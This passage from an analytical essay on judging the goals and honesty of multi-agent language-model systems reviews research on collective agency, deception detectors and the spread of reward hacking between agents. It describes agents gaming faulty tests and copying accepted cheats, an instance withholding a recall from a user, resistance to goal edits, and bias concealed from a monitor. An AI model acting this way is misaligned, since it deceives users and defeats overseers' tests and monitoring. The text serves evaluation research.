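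The assessor should also look at commitments the agent made before the edit. In another of these experiments, the instructions called for a switch from low emissions to profit partway through. Several models that took over after the switch put each quarter's new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the low-emission shares already in the portfolio. They appeared to have adopted the new goal only if one looked at their new purchases and ignored the rest of the portfolio. The wholesaler's agent might likewise stop approving uncertified goods but leave last week's bookings in place.

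If the agent changes the file back, or tells its subagents to ignore the new version, it is less likely to be just copying a pattern. But it may have taken the edit for a mistake or an intrusion. To check, the assessor can make the same edit twice, once through the user's normal channel and once through an account with no authority to change the task. An agent that is faithful to the user should accept the authorised edit and question the other. An agent that restores the old goal both times is protecting the goal itself.

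Subagents complicate this. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal account of goals that accept updates, and calls a goal *recursively corrigible* only if any agents it gives reason to create also have such goals. A coordinating instance might accept the new task file while subagents it started an hour earlier keep clearing the warehouse. The edit would then have changed the coordinating instance's goal but not yet the arrangement's behaviour.

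### Goals from a prompt and goals from training

To test a delegated goal, the assessor changes the coordinating instance's message to subagent A and leaves the task file unchanged. If A reports the recall when the message says "report everything you find", A had no goal of hiding it.

A subagent may be told how to do a task without being told its purpose. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a coordinating instance that needs a figure for GDP growth tells its subagent to get it from the World Bank's website. When retrieval fails, the coordinating instance doesn't learn of the failure and keeps sending requests that fail for the same reason. The subagent would have a reason to look elsewhere if its goal were to find the growth figure, but not if its goal were only to read that website. The assessor can find out which goal a subagent has by blocking the method it was given and seeing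 whether it tries another, provided its instructions allow that.

A trained tendency should survive changes to the task file and the prompts but disappear when the developer swaps the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The model may have learned this tendency in training, since keys in games and stories usually open something, or the prompt may have caused it by explaining what keys and doors do. Replacing the key with a meaningless symbol would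 help to separate the two explanations.

### How fully a model pursues the goal it has

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it can't, or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result).

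Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure each block any number of times with an inaccurate ruler. In this invented example, choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.6 cm. The model gains 1.6 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

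Everitt and colleagues estimated models' abilities by testing each part of a task separately. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because the models took too few measurements. The models could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. Telling them to try harder helped only a little.

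The same comparison could be made for an arrangement. If each subagent reliably finds recalls when that is its only job, but recalled goods often get through when the subagents work together, the arrangement isn't making full use of its abilities to keep recalled goods off the market. But it would be unfair to compare it with an ideal arrangement that never loses a message. The assessor has to treat passing on information as one of the arrangement's abilities, or a communication failure will look like a lack of motivation.

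We can use this measure to assess how fully a system pursues a goal that someone has already specified, but not to discover an unknown goal. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with a harmful goal might behave well when that serves its purpose, so they also looked inside the model. They used its internal activity to recover some of its planned moves and a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal. Its actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned about what to do, its activity carried less information about the map and more about the next move. Someone who holds the representational standard would find this useful evidence about a single instance, but for a collective goal there may be no single network to examine.

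### A definition of a collective agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) avoids that difficulty by looking only at behaviour. It counts a group as a collective agent if treating the group's joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what the group does. This is a demanding form of interpretationism, because the predictions must also hold when someone intervenes on the members.

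They begin with single agents. A *utility function* U assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Let c stand for an agent's circumstances, including how actions lead to results and what other agents do. Something is an agent for U if, in all circumstances, it adopts a policy (a rule for turning observations into actions) that is rational given U. In the version that Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use, this means a best response:

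π(c) maximises E[U | π, c],

so no other policy would give a higher expected utility in those circumstances.

This condition alone is far too easy to satisfy. If U is constant, every policy is equally good, and even a stone counts as an agent. Such a description makes no false predictions because it rules out no behavior. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

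A thermostat fails this test, although McCarthy was willing to ascribe a goal to it. It follows a single policy, turning the heating on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. If someone rewired the furnace so that the "on" signal cooled the house, the thermostat would still send that signal in cold weather, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would learn to do the opposite. The test doesn't rule out every empty description, because a constant utility function still fits any system whose policy varies. An assessor should also require that the goal make some policies irrational.

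For a group, Jørgensen and colleagues compare two causal models. The detailed model contains every member, and the simple one treats some or all of them as a single agent. A mapping τ translates the detailed model's outcomes into the simple model's terms, and a mapping ω translates interventions. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

τ(outcomes of the detailed model after y) = outcomes of the simple model after ω(y).

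The equation means that intervening on the members and then summarising the result gives the same outcome as applying the corresponding change to the single agent. It must also hold when nobody intervenes. If it holds in both cases, and the single agent is non-trivial, we can attribute that agent's goal to the group.

### A whole that pursues what neither part pursues

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world and therefore the reward. The critic predicts the reward that each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility depends only on how accurate that prediction is, so neither has the reward itself as its goal.

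Suppose there are two actions and two states. Action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.6, and action 0 does so with probability 0.3. Otherwise the result is state 0. State 1 brings a reward with probability 0.9, and state 0 with probability 0.2. An accurate critic predicts

action 1: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62,
action 0: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41,

so the actor chooses action 1. Now change the rewards so that state 1 pays with probability 0.1 and state 0 with probability 0.8. The predictions become 0.38 and 0.59, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that wanted the reward would have made both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of these probabilities, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction.

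An actor-critic system as a whole seems to have a reason to manipulate the state of the world, because doing so brings rewards, but a standard analysis finds no such reason in the actor or the critic. Modelling the two as one agent resolves this puzzle, because the reason appears only in that model.

Language models could form a similar system. One instance might try to forecast the revenue from each sales plan, while another chooses the plan with the highest score without knowing that the scores are revenue forecasts. Together they would pursue revenue, but an assessor would find no instruction to make money in their prompts.

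The simple model contains no critic, so we can't use it to predict what will happen if someone tampers with the critic. If a fault made the critic always favour action 0, for example, the system would stop pursuing the reward. Anyone who claims collective agency therefore has to state which interventions the claim covers.

### Two agents that share a goal without being one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues show that two agents with the same goal may not easily form one agent, even if an actor and a critic with different goals can. In their example, each of two agents chooses 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ.

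A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 and 1. But if two agents each give their best response to the other, they can also settle on 0 and 0, since neither can gain by switching alone. The one-agent model leaves out this second stable outcome, so it is not a valid abstraction of the detailed two-agent model.

The one-agent model becomes valid, even with the same payoffs, if each agent chooses as if it were moving first and the other would then adapt. Each sees that choosing 1 will lead the other to choose 1, and both receive 2.

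Something similar could happen to two subagents that both want the stock list to be accurate. They would make fewer mistakes if both used the new product codes, but each keeps using the old ones because the other does. They share a goal and may be copies of one model, but an assessor who treated them as a single agent would wrongly predict that they would switch to the new codes. Finding the same goal in every prompt therefore doesn't establish a collective goal. It also matters whether the instances can coordinate their choices.

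### Treating countries as agents

A one-agent model of a group doesn't have to be perfect. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total and measured how well a one-agent model of each country predicted the results of its citizens' votes on how much pollution to allow. Each citizen benefited to some degree from pollution at home and was harmed by the world total. The researchers then made some citizens favor pollution less, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new outcome.

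For the simple model, they assumed that each country had a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 others. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted that the intervention would not change the result.

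| How citizens' preferences determined the country's choice | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves: payments encourage honest reports, and the country chooses what is best for its citizens in total | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator: one randomly selected citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

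Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, the citizens' total utility has exactly the form that the researchers assumed for countries, so they knew in advance that a perfect one-agent model existed. This makes the 95.0% improvement less impressive. The median vote is a better test because there was no such guarantee. Majority votes can give a group inconsistent judgments, but here median voting gave each country something close to a stable goal.

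The model fails because a different citizen may decide each time, so the country has no lasting goal for the network to learn, even though the random dictator is as rational as any other citizen. Software that sent each shipment to a randomly chosen instance, some cautious and others inclined to sell, would create the same problem. Each decision might serve some instance's goal, but we would predict the next decision badly if we attributed a single goal to the whole arrangement.

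### When a collective agent cannot emerge

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't form a non-trivial agent if two conditions both hold: each member within the supposed agent has a policy that stays fixed when circumstances change, and the translation preserves every distinction in what the supposed agent observes. This result holds at least when the simple model is a *strong* abstraction, meaning that every possible setting of it corresponds to some intervention on the detailed model.

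If no member ever changes its policy, their combined policy doesn't change either, and a non-trivial agent has to change its policy in some circumstances. Without the condition about observations, the combined policy could appear to change when it hadn't. Suppose a script holds back recalled goods but ships goods with damaged labels, and the simple model records both as "goods with a problem". If recalls become more common, the script will seem to have become more cautious about problems, though its rules haven't changed.

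Fixed weights do not by themselves rule out a collective agent, because whether an instance has a fixed policy depends on what the modeller counts as an observation. If everything in the context is an observation, each instance follows one unchanging rule, and even a single instance is at most a trivial agent. If the modeller instead treats the news that a carrier has doubled its prices as a change in circumstances, an instance that responds by choosing another carrier has changed its policy. The theorem is easiest to apply to ordinary code in an arrangement, such as a script that forwards every report or counts votes.

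### What remains to be done for language models

Jørgensen and colleagues discuss how their account might apply to language models but don't test it on any. One possible use is oversight by debate, where two models argue against each other in front of a judge. Debate works only if the debaters really are opponents. If they behaved like one agent with a goal other than finding the truth, the judge would lose the protection that debate is supposed to provide.

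To apply the definition, someone would have to propose a utility function for the group, say what counts as an intervention on a language model instance (such as changing its prompt or the prices it sees), and measure how the instance responds. Language models are not perfect maximisers, so the definition would also need a looser notion of rationality, which the framework allows but doesn't specify. The account describes stable outcomes, so it doesn't cover groups whose members keep adjusting to one another without settling. Jørgensen and colleagues would like a theory that predicts when collective agency will emerge, and their impossibility result is only a first part of it.

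### Looking for coordination in the data

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a method that doesn't require a model of the members' goals. Ten GPT-4.1 agents played a guessing game. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

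The game is hard for agents that all think alike. Suppose the target is 134. If all ten guess 13, the total is 130, and if all ten guess 14, it is 140. They can alternate between these forever. To reach 134, some have to guess higher than others.

Riedl tested 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules and a recommended strategy. In the second, each agent also received a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, each agent also received a persona and an instruction to consider what the other agents might do.

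To measure whether a group was more than a collection of separate agents, Riedl used *synergy*, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. If two people each toss a coin and win when the coins match, neither coin alone says anything about whether they have won, but the two together settle it. One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. If S is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than all the agents' separate contributions do. To rule out chance, Riedl compared the results with shuffled data in which the agents' guesses no longer lined up the same way.

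After this correction, the typical value of S was above zero in all three conditions, but this evidence comes from pooling the groups. Individually, only about 3.5% of groups passed the test at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. About 32% of groups passed a separate test of synergy between pairs of agents.

The conditions differed most clearly on a test of whether three agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's next error. The guesses did so reliably only when the agents had been told to think about the others. These agents also took on more distinct and stable roles. But the guesses of the best pair usually predicted the error about as well as those of all three, so the groups seem to have been well aligned without depending on complicated interactions. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group.

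Integration did not clearly help the groups win, as success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Groups did better when they combined synergy with *redundancy* (overlap in the information that different agents provided), but neither predicted success alone. Success rates varied widely among other models. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B won between 5.5% and 14% of games, depending on the condition, and groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash won between 60% and 75%. Agents using Qwen3 often got stuck reasoning about what the others might be doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

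These experiments are better evidence of coordination than of a collective goal. Every agent's prompt already contained the goal of matching the number, so the groups didn't need one that their members lacked. Synergy also need not serve a goal. As Riedl notes, it occurs in very simple systems, and a group that swings predictably between too high and too low may show it without getting closer to the target. An assessor could learn more by changing the target partway through the game. A group that moved towards the new target, with different agents making up for one another's guesses, would be responding to its circumstances the way Jørgensen and colleagues require.

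### Whether behaviour can settle which goal it is

All these tests face the old objection that any behaviour fits more than one goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse running through a maze towards some cheese. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering about is as good a way of seeking cheese as any other, so we learn nothing about the mouse's goal from its behaviour.

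Adding a second mouse makes goal-directedness harder to measure. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what each expects the other to do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective, measurable property. A high score means only that a certain formal model fits the system.

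The same behaviour can fit more than one goal. Arghal and colleagues mention a proof by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design new environments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. But the proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and pursues its goal perfectly in every new environment, which is unlikely to be true of a language model.

But an assessor rarely needs to identify a single goal. They only need to rule out goals that would lead to different actions in the situations that matter. McCarthy's rule for beliefs also applies to goals, so when several explain the behaviour about equally well, we should attribute only what they have in common. An interpretationist can also accept much of Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion, because interpretationists justify attributing a goal by how well the description fits the system. Someone who thinks goals are internal states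 will want more evidence, but can still use the behaviour to decide what to look for.

In variant 4, the coordinating instance may have told its subagents not to report problems because it wanted the sale approved, wanted short reports, or wanted to please a user who seemed eager to sell. The assessor can test these explanations by repeating the job with one change at a time.

| Change | If it wants sales approved | If it wants short reports | If it wants to please the user |
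|---|---|---|---|
| The user now hopes for a reason to cancel the sale | Still discourages reports of problems | Still discourages them | Asks for problems |
| Another program shortens all reports, so their length no longer matters | Still discourages reports of problems | Has no reason to discourage them | Still discourages them |
| The software makes subagents report every recall they find | Looks for another way, such as not assigning anyone to read recall notices | Asks for each recall in a single line | Looks for another way while the user seems eager to sell |

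If the instruction disappears only when report length stops mattering, the wish for short reports best explains it. The assessor still won't know whether the instance wanted to save time or space in its context, but the wholesaler doesn't need to know that to decide what to do about lot 7.

These trials test the coordinating instance. To test the whole arrangement, the assessor can replace that instance's instructions with neutral ones and see whether problems now reach the user. If they do, the assessor need not look for a collective goal. If bad news starts getting lost by another route, and this happens again each time the assessor blocks one, then the claim that the arrangement "is trying to get sales approved" predicts a pattern that no single instance's goal explains. If bad news is lost at only one point, and gets through once that point is repaired, the arrangement has a fault rather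 than a collective goal.

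## Judging honesty and reading test results

Falsehood is neither necessary nor sufficient for lying, so the false statement that the user received in all four variants doesn't by itself show that the system lied. The wholesaler may still naturally complain that it did, if they sell the shipment and then learn of the recall.

### What makes a statement a lie

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions. A liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner still lied. Someone who sincerely but wrongly reports that an enemy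 has weapons of mass destruction hasn't lied.

The verdict therefore depends on which entity made the statement and what information it had received. The coordinating instance wrote to the user, so the assessor should look at its beliefs first. Subagent A believed that the maker had recalled lot 7, but it told the user nothing, and omission alone is not lying under this definition.

Silence can count as a statement if people have agreed on what it means. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took his silence as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. A's silence in variant 1 could also be a lie if A knew of a rule that subagents must report every recall they find and wanted to mislead the coordinating instance. No such rule applied in variant 4.

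In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili argues that people also lie when they flatly assert something they think is probably false, even if they aren't certain it's false. Marsili separates lying from misleading. In one example, a company discovers that the batteries in its new e-cigarettes can explode. The board tells the marketing division to say only that the smoke is safe, which is true. The company misleads its customers without lying to them. The coordinating instance in variant 4 would similarly mislead the user without lying if it said that it had received no reports of problems.

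### Verdicts on the four variants

In every variant, A believed that the maker had recalled lot 7, and B believed that the shipment came from lot 7.

| Variant | What the coordinating instance believed | What the arrangement could have used | What went wrong | Did the coordinating instance lie about the shipment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither fact | Both facts, if it had asked the subagents while they were still running | Ignorance | No |
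| 2 | Neither fact | Both notes in shared memory | Failed retrieval | No |
| 3 | Uncertain: it had both facts in its context but may have given them no weight | Both facts, already in the context of the instance that answered | Disregard of evidence | Only if it thought the firm probably must not sell and wanted the user to think otherwise |
| 4 | Neither fact, though it knew it had told the subagents not to report problems | Both facts, if it had let the subagents report them | Arranged ignorance | Not on the usual definition |

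The answer could be an ordinary lie only in variant 3. The verdict on variant 4 is the most open to dispute.

### Whether arranged ignorance is deception

The usual definition of a lie restates an earlier one by the philosopher Isenberg, who called a lie a statement "made by one who does not believe it". The usual definition requires more, that the speaker believe the statement is false. The coordinating instance may have avoided the evidence so thoroughly that it had no view on whether the firm could sell. Its confident answer would then be a lie in Isenberg's sense but not in the usual one.

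The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has a separate category, bullshit, for people who say whatever suits their purpose without caring whether it is true. This category fits the coordinating instance fairly well if the instance would have approved the sale regardless of what the subagents found, though not perfectly, because telling them not to report problems suggests some concern about what they might find.

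Perhaps the arrangement lied even though none of its instances did. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, discusses a similar case among people. In 2019 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, contradicting what the agency's scientists had written for years. Hormio argues that the agency lied even if its head sincerely believed the statement. On this account, an honest group statement must fit with what the group knows and has said before, unless the group gives a coherent reason for the change. The group must also have formed its position in good faith. A group's knowledge can include information in its files if the right members can reach it through the group's normal lines of communication.

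The notes in variant 2 may count as group knowledge by this standard, since the coordinating instance could have opened them. But Hormio allows for honest mistakes and counts a statement as a lie only if it knowingly disregards what the group knows. In variant 4 the instruction cut off communication, so A's discovery arguably never became the arrangement's knowledge, and the answer didn't contradict anything the arrangement knew. The answer would still fail the condition of good faith if the coordinating instance gave the instruction to keep bad news away. For Hormio, an answer that fails this condition may be a lie or bullshit, but the failure doesn't prove either.

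Hormio also suggests that a few false statements may be a mistake, but a frequently repeated one is a lie. This distinction is less useful for software, because a faulty search can produce the same false answer a thousand times without any intent to deceive.

An account of group lies also has to keep groups from escaping the charge too easily. According to a review of *The Epistemology of Groups* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Lackey raises this problem for the view that a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to accept. On that view, if the board of a tobacco company formally accepted that cigarettes were safe, the company would believe it and would no longer be lying to its customers. Likewise, if an arrangement believed whatever its records listed as settled, anyone could make its answers honest by editing the records to match. Considering only the instance that writes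 to the user would create another loophole, because a developer could have one instance read the bad news and withhold it from the instance that talks to customers.

We can close that loophole without calling variant 4 a lie, because deception doesn't require a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. If the coordinating instance silenced its subagents so that the user would think the goods were fit to sell even if they weren't, it was being deceptive when it gave the instruction. This is true even though it had no belief about lot 7 when it answered. If it only wanted short reports, it was careless rather than deceptive. The assessor has to test the coordinating instance's goal to tell which it was.

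### Labelling examples for a deception detector

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind study *deception detectors*, which are meant to reveal strategic deception even when a model's behaviour doesn't. One common design is a probe trained on the model's internal activity. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacked such examples in 2025, for three main reasons.

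Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect's body misleads predators, but the insect isn't trying to mislead anyone. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what the other players will think, and deception detectors are supposed to find this kind of deception.

The model may also be playing a part. In an example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering eyes in the style of a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been speaking a false line as an actor does, without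 trying to fool anyone.

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Researchers often find out what a model believes in one context and call it deceptive if it says the opposite in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, whereas telling it to stop roleplaying nearly always worked in the MASK scenarios. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about what it was, in which case Gemini was answering honestly.

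They consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could use the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this gives them no labelled examples of deception that the model doesn't write out. Training a false belief into a model doesn't help much, since researchers must then check whether the model holds it. A detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic deception, but nobody could show this without good examples of strategic deception.

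Smith and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to a lack of independent evidence about goals. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its beliefs and its goals, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are further statements. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents that take other actions, such as running code, though their behavior may have more possible explanations.

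### What several instances add to the problem

When a system has several instances, researchers can mislabel an example by looking at the wrong unit. In a made-up case, they collect 100 false answers like the one about lot 7, and label an answer deceptive if anything in the arrangement's combined logs contradicts it. They label all 100 deceptive.

| What had happened | Number of answers | Did the answering instance lie? |
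|---|---|---|
| Subagents never reported the facts (variant 1) | 40 | No |
| Search missed the notes (variant 2) | 30 | No |
| Notes were in context but had no effect (variant 3) | 20 | No |
| Instance believed the recall covered the shipment (variant 3) | 10 | Yes |

A perfect lie detector, applied to the instance that answered, would flag 10 answers and appear to miss 90. A program that flagged an answer whenever a recall appeared in the logs would get a perfect score. Researchers who used these labels to choose a detector would wrongly choose the program.

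Labelling each answer by what the answering instance had in its context avoids this mistake but misses deception in variant 4. Any deception by the coordinating instance happened when it instructed its subagents, possibly an hour before it wrote to the user and before any instance had read about lot 7. A detector would therefore need to check those instructions, not just the final answer.

Smith and colleagues discuss an example from Farquhar and colleagues that already involves two instances. One instance summarises a loan application, and the other reads the summary and makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically. Smith and colleagues think this was probably a reflex and not a plan to fool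 the monitor, but they say finding out would take further investigation.

The second instance makes the example even harder to label. It may reject an applicant because the summary is critical, without learning the applicant's nationality. If asked whether nationality affected its decision, it can sincerely say no. That answer would be false, because nationality affected the summary, but examining the second instance alone wouldn't reveal this.

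### Reading out beliefs and goals

Better methods for looking inside models might settle some of these questions. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes reading out a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Similarly, an instance in which "recall" and "lot 7" are active might believe that the maker has recalled the lot, or might only be considering the possibility.

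Chalmers's long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, the judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. In variant 3, a reliable log would show whether the coordinating instance judged that the recall covered the shipment.

Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. Researchers have edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises people to fly there to see it. But the edited model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", so the edit may not have produced a robust belief. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into millions of features, are better at finding concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, than complete claims. Probes can detect claims, but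 researchers usually have to decide in advance which ones to look for, and it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that internal evidence can't identify these attitudes without evidence of how the system behaves in many situations. Its main example is the difference between believing a claim and *accepting* it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. During a trial, a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Both states affect what a system does, and a probe meant to detect one could easily detect the other instead. We normally tell them apart by seeing what changes them, since beliefs respond to evidence while acceptance also depends on what is at stake.

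In the shipment case, an assessor could make a mistake more serious while leaving the evidence the same. If an instance that had treated the goods as sound now asks for another check, it may have accepted that they were sound without believing it. This isn't conclusive, because an instance that believed it but wasn't certain might also ask for one.

Friedman and Duede support their view with a case from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields, which they use to find objects in the dark. Scientists studied how these fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish catch prey that such signals mainly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that cover less of the body. When they tried these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

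The disagreement with Chalmers is smaller than it may seem, because he counts changes in behaviour after an intervention as evidence about what an internal state represents, and he allows an interpreter to use facts about the system's environment. Behaviour alone may not settle variant 3 either, so an assessor with access to the weights should combine behavioural and internal evidence. The assessor can do this by altering the state that seems to represent the recall and checking whether the instance's answers change across many kinds of task.

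Even a perfect thought log of one instance could miss information that the arrangement relies on. In variant 2, the coordinating instance's log would correctly contain nothing about a recall. But an assessor who read only this log wouldn't know that shared memory held two notes that might lead another instance to refuse the sale tomorrow.

An instance's goal may also refer to something outside it. Suppose an instance intends to release every lot that isn't on the hold list, but hasn't opened the list yet. Its internal activity could be the same whether the list names lot 7 or lot 8, but the firm would ship different goods. Chalmers discusses a general version of this problem. According to *externalist* theories, what a mental state is about depends partly on the environment, so an interpreter may need to examine the environment as well as the system. For an instance in an arrangement, that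 environment includes the stores, the search software and the other instances.

### How a team changes a model's behaviour

Testing a model alone can give misleading results because other instances' work changes what the model reads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this effect for *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The study ran 17 experiments, planned in advance, with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

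Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code or reported the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass it. Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software usually labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

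Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated, but 33% cheated in the first round of teamwork, while the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

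Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

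Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. When an honest agent warned the others in the team chat, 20% cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

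Someone who tested gpt-5.6-luna only by itself would have seriously underestimated how often it would cheat in a team. Adding the sentence about acceptance to the lone test would have revealed much of the danger. Lone tests can therefore be useful if they include the kinds of text the instance will read at work. For example, a coordinating instance that always withholds recalled goods in a lone test might approve them after reading a shared record of similar sales marked "accepted".

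The exact rates may not apply to shipments, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The models may also rank differently. In another study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5.

### A goal of the group, or influence between its members

Vaid explains the results by social influence, though a team in which nearly every agent cheats may look like a group with a goal of its own. When cheats are accepted, agents learn what the system tolerates, much as people break a rule more readily when they see others get away with it. Agents can also learn a working method from the record, which may be why many of them copied rejected cheats.

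Several results favour this explanation over a group goal. One sentence about acceptance led agents working alone to cheat. Agents also copied an accepted cheat nearly as often when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) as when it presented it as a teammate's (84 of 84).

The tendency to cheat didn't last well either. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. If cheating had been a lasting goal of the group, we would expect it to survive a new task or a change of members better than this.

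What each agent had read is enough to explain these results, so we don't need to attribute a further goal to the group. However, the experiments didn't directly test for one. A researcher could do so by removing the shared record. If the agents then found another way to pass the cheat on, that would be some evidence of a collective goal. Even without such a goal, the overall rate of cheating depends on the setup, including which agents see one another's work and when the software accepts it.

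### What the assessor should record

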